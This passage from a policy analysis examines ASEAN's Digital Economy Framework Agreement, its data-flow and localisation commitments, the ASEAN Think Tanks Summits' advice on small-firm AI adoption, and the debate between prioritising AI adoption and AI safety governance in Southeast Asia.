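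A newer forecast makes the 2030 date look optimistic. Cepeda reports that Google, the Singapore state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain expect the region's digital economy to reach $368 billion in 2026 and to pass $1 trillion only by 2035. It would have to grow by about 28% a year from 2026 to reach $1 trillion in 2030, and by about 53% to reach $2 trillion. This comparison is rough because the two studies may count different activities. But even if DEFA starts on time, it will have been in force for less than four years by the end of 2030.

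Nobody can measure DEFA's effect until it has been in force for some time. Its flexible design might then help researchers, who could compare countries that join a payments or data project early with those that wait. They would have to adjust for how prepared each country was, because those that join early are likely to be the best prepared.

### What DEFA does about data

The text of the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) was unpublished when it was signed. 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, found none of the agreement's articles published in the sources it had checked by 15 November. The discussion below therefore relies on official summaries and commentators.

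DEFA is legally binding, and the Singapore government's summary includes common rules on cross-border data flows. But a binding treaty can contain soft clauses, such as promises to cooperate or to "endeavour" to do something, and the summaries do not separate these from firm obligations. *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK, reports one commitment that sounds definite, a ban on import duties on digital transmissions. The WTO members' own moratorium on these duties lapsed in March 2026.

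The commitment on localisation is probably looser. In June, techUK expected DEFA to ban only "unnecessary" localisation, according to the copy of its article on wired-gov. If that wording survived, the strength of the ban depends largely on who decides what is necessary. The OECD's comparison of earlier agreements shows two approaches. Under the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade pact between ASEAN, China and four other countries, a government may restrict data where "it considers" this necessary, and other members may not dispute measures it takes for essential security. Under the CPTPP, a restriction must not go further than its purpose requires.

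Under RCEP's wording, Indonesia could keep its data storage rules for banks by declaring them necessary. Under the CPTPP's wording, another member could challenge the rules by arguing that a duty to hand over records on request would achieve the same purpose. That argument would not apply if DEFA excluded financial services from its data-flow obligations, as the e-commerce agreement it replaces does.

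When Gan Kim Yong described DEFA's safeguards on data flows, he did not say who would judge whether a government had used them properly. In *Southeast Asia's Digital Frontier*, an article for a free-market foundation, Scott also notes that members can make exceptions on data flows. He cites the US-ASEAN Business Council's warning that a phased timetable without clear milestones could leave the region only partly integrated.

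SIIA appears to have got its broadest and most widely shared request on data, since DEFA contains rules on data flows with safeguards. The official summaries do not mention its proposal that all members join the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules. Governments have also left much of the practical work for later, including choosing the sectors in which willing countries will let data move. For the booking company, the first useful change may well come from Indonesia, if it issues the regulations that its own law has needed since 2022.

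## Think tank summits and the turn to AI

SIIA also advises ASEAN more directly through the yearly ASEAN Think Tanks Summit (ATTS). The first summit, in 2024, discussed the digital economy in general terms. By 2026, the digital part of the programme was about how small firms could adopt artificial intelligence (AI), which SIIA was also discussing with multinationals in Singapore.

### How a recommendation reaches ASEAN

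In 2026 the process began with focus groups, small expert meetings on a single subject. According to SIIA (2026), the AI group's recommendations would go to the summit for further discussion and then feed into a policy memorandum. The memorandum would go to the ASEAN Secretariat and the member states' permanent representatives (their ambassadors to ASEAN in Jakarta) before the leaders met in November. SIIA's *ATTS Focus Group on Strengthening ASEAN's Energy Security and Regional Economic Resilience* (2026) describes the same process for a group on energy.

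The think tanks met two months before the leaders in 2026, compared with 24 days in 2025, so governments had more time to read their advice. But governments have no duty to reply, and AI was one of six subjects at the 2026 think tank summit, which also included energy, sustainability and security.

Governments provide much of the summits' funding. The German foreign ministry helped fund the first summit through GIZ, a federal development enterprise (ASEAN, 2024). SIIA's *2nd ASEAN Think Tank Summit* (2025) adds Australia, Switzerland and two Singapore ministries as funders. The 2026 event page, SIIA's *3rd ASEAN Think Tanks Summit (ATTS)*, names no funders. Unlike the technology companies that sponsored SIIA's earlier reports, these governments do not sell cloud services, but Singapore does have a digital trade policy to promote.

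### Three summits

The digital subject became narrower each year, while the DEFA talks moved towards their end.

| Summit | Digital subject | State of the DEFA talks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2024 | Digital connectivity and competitiveness | One year in |
| 2 October 2025 | Online scams and digital trust | 22 days before substantial conclusion |
| 14–15 September 2026 | AI adoption by SMEs | Finished, with the signing two months away |

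These dates limit how much the summits could have influenced the treaty. Only the first memorandum arrived while ministers still had a year of negotiation ahead. According to Cepeda, DEFA strengthens cooperation against online scams, but the meeting on 2 October 2025 is unlikely to have been the reason, because the text was nearly complete by then.

The organisers also choose subjects with the governments' priorities in mind. SIIA aligned the 2025 summit with the theme of Malaysia's year as ASEAN chair and drew on the Philippines' theme in 2026. Some agreement between the think tanks and the governments is therefore to be expected, for example on AI adoption. ASEAN governments had already called AI a "key enabler" of the region's digital future in the *2026 Ha Noi Digital Declaration* (2026). In June 2026, two months before the focus group met, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo,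 said Singapore would use its turn as chair to build on Philippine efforts to get more small firms using AI. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports that the plan includes shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders.

If Singapore carries out this plan in 2027, it will be doing roughly what the think tanks discussed, but it announced the plan before they discussed it. Other organisations also give similar advice. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from the regional economic research institute ERIA, calls for support for AI adoption by small firms. Better evidence of influence would be a proposal that no government had yet announced, followed by an official decision that cited the memorandum.

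The summits are better evidence of which problems experts from different countries are willing to raise together. They also give researchers a chance to be heard by officials. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, opened the 2026 summit before more than 150 people, up from almost 100 at each of the first two. He said ASEAN had to make sure the benefits of AI were widely shared (Baharudin, 2026, *ASEAN risks irrelevance as sub-groupings grow, Sec-Gen Kao warns*). The sessions were closed to the public, and SIIA's event page lists their subjects but not their recommendations. The August focus group is therefore a more useful guide to what the think tanks had in mind on AI.

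### Small firms and AI

The Tech for Good Institute, which leads the digital work of the ATTS, convened the group online on 12 August 2026. The institute's *Building the AI Capabilities Southeast Asia's SMEs Need to Stay Competitive* (2026) lists participants from Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Laos and Timor-Leste. Indonesia and Malaysia are missing from the list, although both have large economies. The meeting was also small. The caption to the group photograph names fifteen people, seven of them from the Tech for Good Institute or SIIA.

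In its account, SIIA names three barriers to AI adoption: poor digital infrastructure, lack of trust, and too little support tailored to individual firms. The Tech for Good Institute gives more detail on trust, which it calls the strongest predictor of whether a firm has started to adopt AI. Owners want to know how an AI company will use their business data and who is responsible when the output is wrong.

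An earlier meeting, which the institute held in April with the Philippine branch of ASEAN's business advisory council, had put more weight on skills. It was part of a study with LinkedIn. In Tech for Good Institute's *Charting the Future* (2026), half of the small firms that do not use AI give a lack of skills as their main reason, and 79% of workers who use AI taught themselves. Distrust and a lack of skills can both keep firms from using AI, since an owner who distrusts a tool has little reason to learn it. But they call for different policies, because free courses would do little for a restaurant owner whose main worry is that a chatbot company will keep the customer list.

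The August participants also thought that most small firms use AI for the wrong things, saving time on single tasks, such as writing an advertisement, when the real return comes from changing a whole process. The institute gives the example of a process cut from four days to 30 minutes, but does not identify the firm or the process. Participants discussed training business leaders and working with outside partners to help owners make such changes. According to research presented at the meeting, projects with a partner are about twice as likely to end in adoption. This may overstate the value of partners, because a firm that can find and pay one is probably better organised to begin with.

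Participants agreed that support should start by assessing each firm's readiness, then provide help designed for its industry. A small restaurant and a manufacturer need different courses. Vietnam has the most ambitious plan of this kind, which is to give at least 500,000 small and medium-sized firms assessments, advice and training by 2030, and to help at least 300,000 of them adopt digital platforms and AI. Thailand shares the cost when small craft and cultural businesses bring generative AI into their work.

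No widely used index measures small firms' readiness, so there is no good way to tell which countries' firms need the most help. Even the basic figures vary. The institute's August article says that micro, small and medium-sized firms provide 85% of employment in ASEAN, while its April article gives 67% for small and medium-sized firms. The August article also says AI could contribute up to 18% to the region's GDP, while the April article cites a boost of $270 billion, which is less than 9% of that GDP. The estimates probably differ in their dates or methods, but a finance minister would need to know which one to use for planning.

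SIIA and the institute also report support for what SIIA calls "proportionate governance", under which a firm's obligations depend on the risk of its AI use rather than the size of the firm. A two-person clinic that used AI to read X-rays would face strict rules, while a large retailer that used it to draft product descriptions would face few. Small firms would avoid a good deal of paperwork but would not be exempt where a mistake could injure someone. Participants discussed certification, a published list of trusted tools, and sandboxes for firms unsure which tools are safe.

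### Multinationals and data centres

SIIA launched *Tested Through Turmoil*, its report on Singapore's competitiveness, on 3 August 2026, nine days before the focus group met. Two ministers spoke at the launch, which was part of a forum for more than 320 people. SIIA had passed the multinationals' views to the Economic Strategy Review. One of the ministers, Jeffrey Siow, described the review's final recommendations as a roadmap for the next five to ten years, according to SIIA (2026). The companies had a more direct route to policymakers than the think tanks have through a memorandum to ASEAN, though this does not show which of the companies' ideas the government took up.

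One of the report's twelve recommendations is for Singapore to work more closely with multinationals on AI adoption. Others concern apprenticeships and rules for "fractional" employment, in which a worker divides time between employers. SIIA also advises Singapore-based investors to learn more about neighbouring countries' plans for the digital economy.

SIIA expects opportunities for AI data centres near Singapore, in the special economic zone Singapore shares with the Malaysian state of Johor, on the Indonesian islands of Batam, Bintan and Karimun, and in Sumatra. In its 2023 report, SIIA described how Singapore's pause on new data centres moved investment to Malaysia and Indonesia. The new report presents a similar division of labour as good for both sides, with Singapore supplying finance and connections and its neighbours supplying the sites.

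The plan makes economic sense, since Singapore has little land and its neighbours want investment. It would also suit Equinix, one of the report's two supporters. But the neighbours would have to supply the electricity, and customers' data would have to cross a border to reach the machines. SIIA's *Powering the Digital Future*, a separate report on renewable power for businesses, discusses the energy problem and names generative AI among the causes of digital growth.

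### ASEAN's own rules on AI

The August participants wanted ASEAN to make better use of its voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in February 2024, by adding simple document templates for small firms. They did not ask for new AI laws. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025), the secretary-general called the guide a baseline standard and noted that digital ministers had approved an expanded guide and a Responsible AI Roadmap in January 2025. The expansion deals with generative AI.

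Brunei cited ASEAN's voluntary guide as a key source when it wrote its own in 2025, according to *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, an analysis on Fulcrum, a website of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. But the guide cannot keep national rules from diverging. Vietnam passed the region's first AI law in December 2025, to take effect in stages over four years from March 2026, and Thailand is drafting one. Malaysia and Singapore rely mainly on voluntary frameworks. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had yet to put even data protection laws into effect when the analysis appeared in February 2026. A small firm that sells an AI tool in Vietnam has to obey Vietnamese law even if it follows ASEAN's templates.

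DEFA is binding, so it could in principle narrow these differences. Fulcrum expected it to include a chapter on emerging issues that would bring standards and practices closer together. Cepeda lists AI among the subjects on which DEFA sets common rules. JETRO (2026), however, concluded that the provisions on emerging technologies provide for cooperation and sharing best practice but impose no binding obligations. JETRO's reading is plausible, although it predates the final text, which is still unpublished. Eleven governments had to agree, and it would have been difficult to bind a country to detailed duties on AI if it had no data protection law.

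If JETRO is right, DEFA may support AI mainly in indirect ways. The April participants saw DEFA as a way to spread training, for instance through shared online courses and certificates that employers in other countries would recognise. Its provisions on the movement of digitally skilled workers could support this even if its AI provisions impose no obligations.

### Adoption first or safety first

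SIIA's work presents AI as a technology for firms to learn, adopt, trust and supply with electricity. SIIA's account of the focus group, its press release for *Tested Through Turmoil* and the published agendas of the three summits do not mention the dangers of the most advanced models, such as helping people build weapons or acting in ways their operators did not intend. "Trust" in these documents mostly concerns scams, business data and responsibility for errors. The full report or the closed sessions may have discussed the dangers of advanced models.

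Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) put safety first in *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way*. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published the report with AI Safety Asia, where two of the three work. They review AI policy in all eleven Southeast Asian countries and find persistent gaps, including in national plans for managing AI risks. They want ASEAN to harmonise its members' approaches and cooperate on research, training and the management of risks, including catastrophic ones. They do not oppose AI adoption, and they praise the region's work on open-source AI and multilingual models.

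Their recommendations also come partly from six roundtables that AI Safety Asia organised. Meetings about safety or skills are biased towards their own subject, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

The case for putting adoption first is that small firms employ most of the region's workers and could soon fall behind larger competitors. Governments already know how to run training schemes and share costs. They have much less control over the companies that build the strongest models, most of which are American or Chinese.

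The same dependence makes safety a concern, because a firm that buys a foreign model cannot inspect it, and most ASEAN governments would struggle to test it alone. Analysts quoted in VCCI's *ASEAN gears up for digital pact* (2026) say the real measure of DEFA will be whether members can respond to the risks of technologies like AI. In October 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, warned about the growing autonomy of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. CNA's *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair* (2026) reports the warning alongside his plans for Singapore's year as ASEAN chair.

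This warning matters more for small firms that follow the focus group's advice to change whole processes. A furniture maker who uses AI to write advertisements can read each one before it goes out. If the same owner lets an agent take orders, buy timber and pay suppliers, they may discover a mistake only after the money has gone. Proportionate rules would cover the payments if regulators classed them as a risky use. But the owner would still need to know how often the model behind the agent makes such mistakes, and measuring that takes expertise.

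Someone would therefore need to test the tools on the trusted list that participants discussed. The ASEAN AI Safety Network may be a candidate. Malaysia led work on the network, which ASEAN leaders were due to approve in October 2025. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* describes plans for a permanent secretariat in Malaysia and for joint research with companies and universities. With enough staff and money, the network could test the tools that small firms are most likely to buy and publish the results for all eleven countries.
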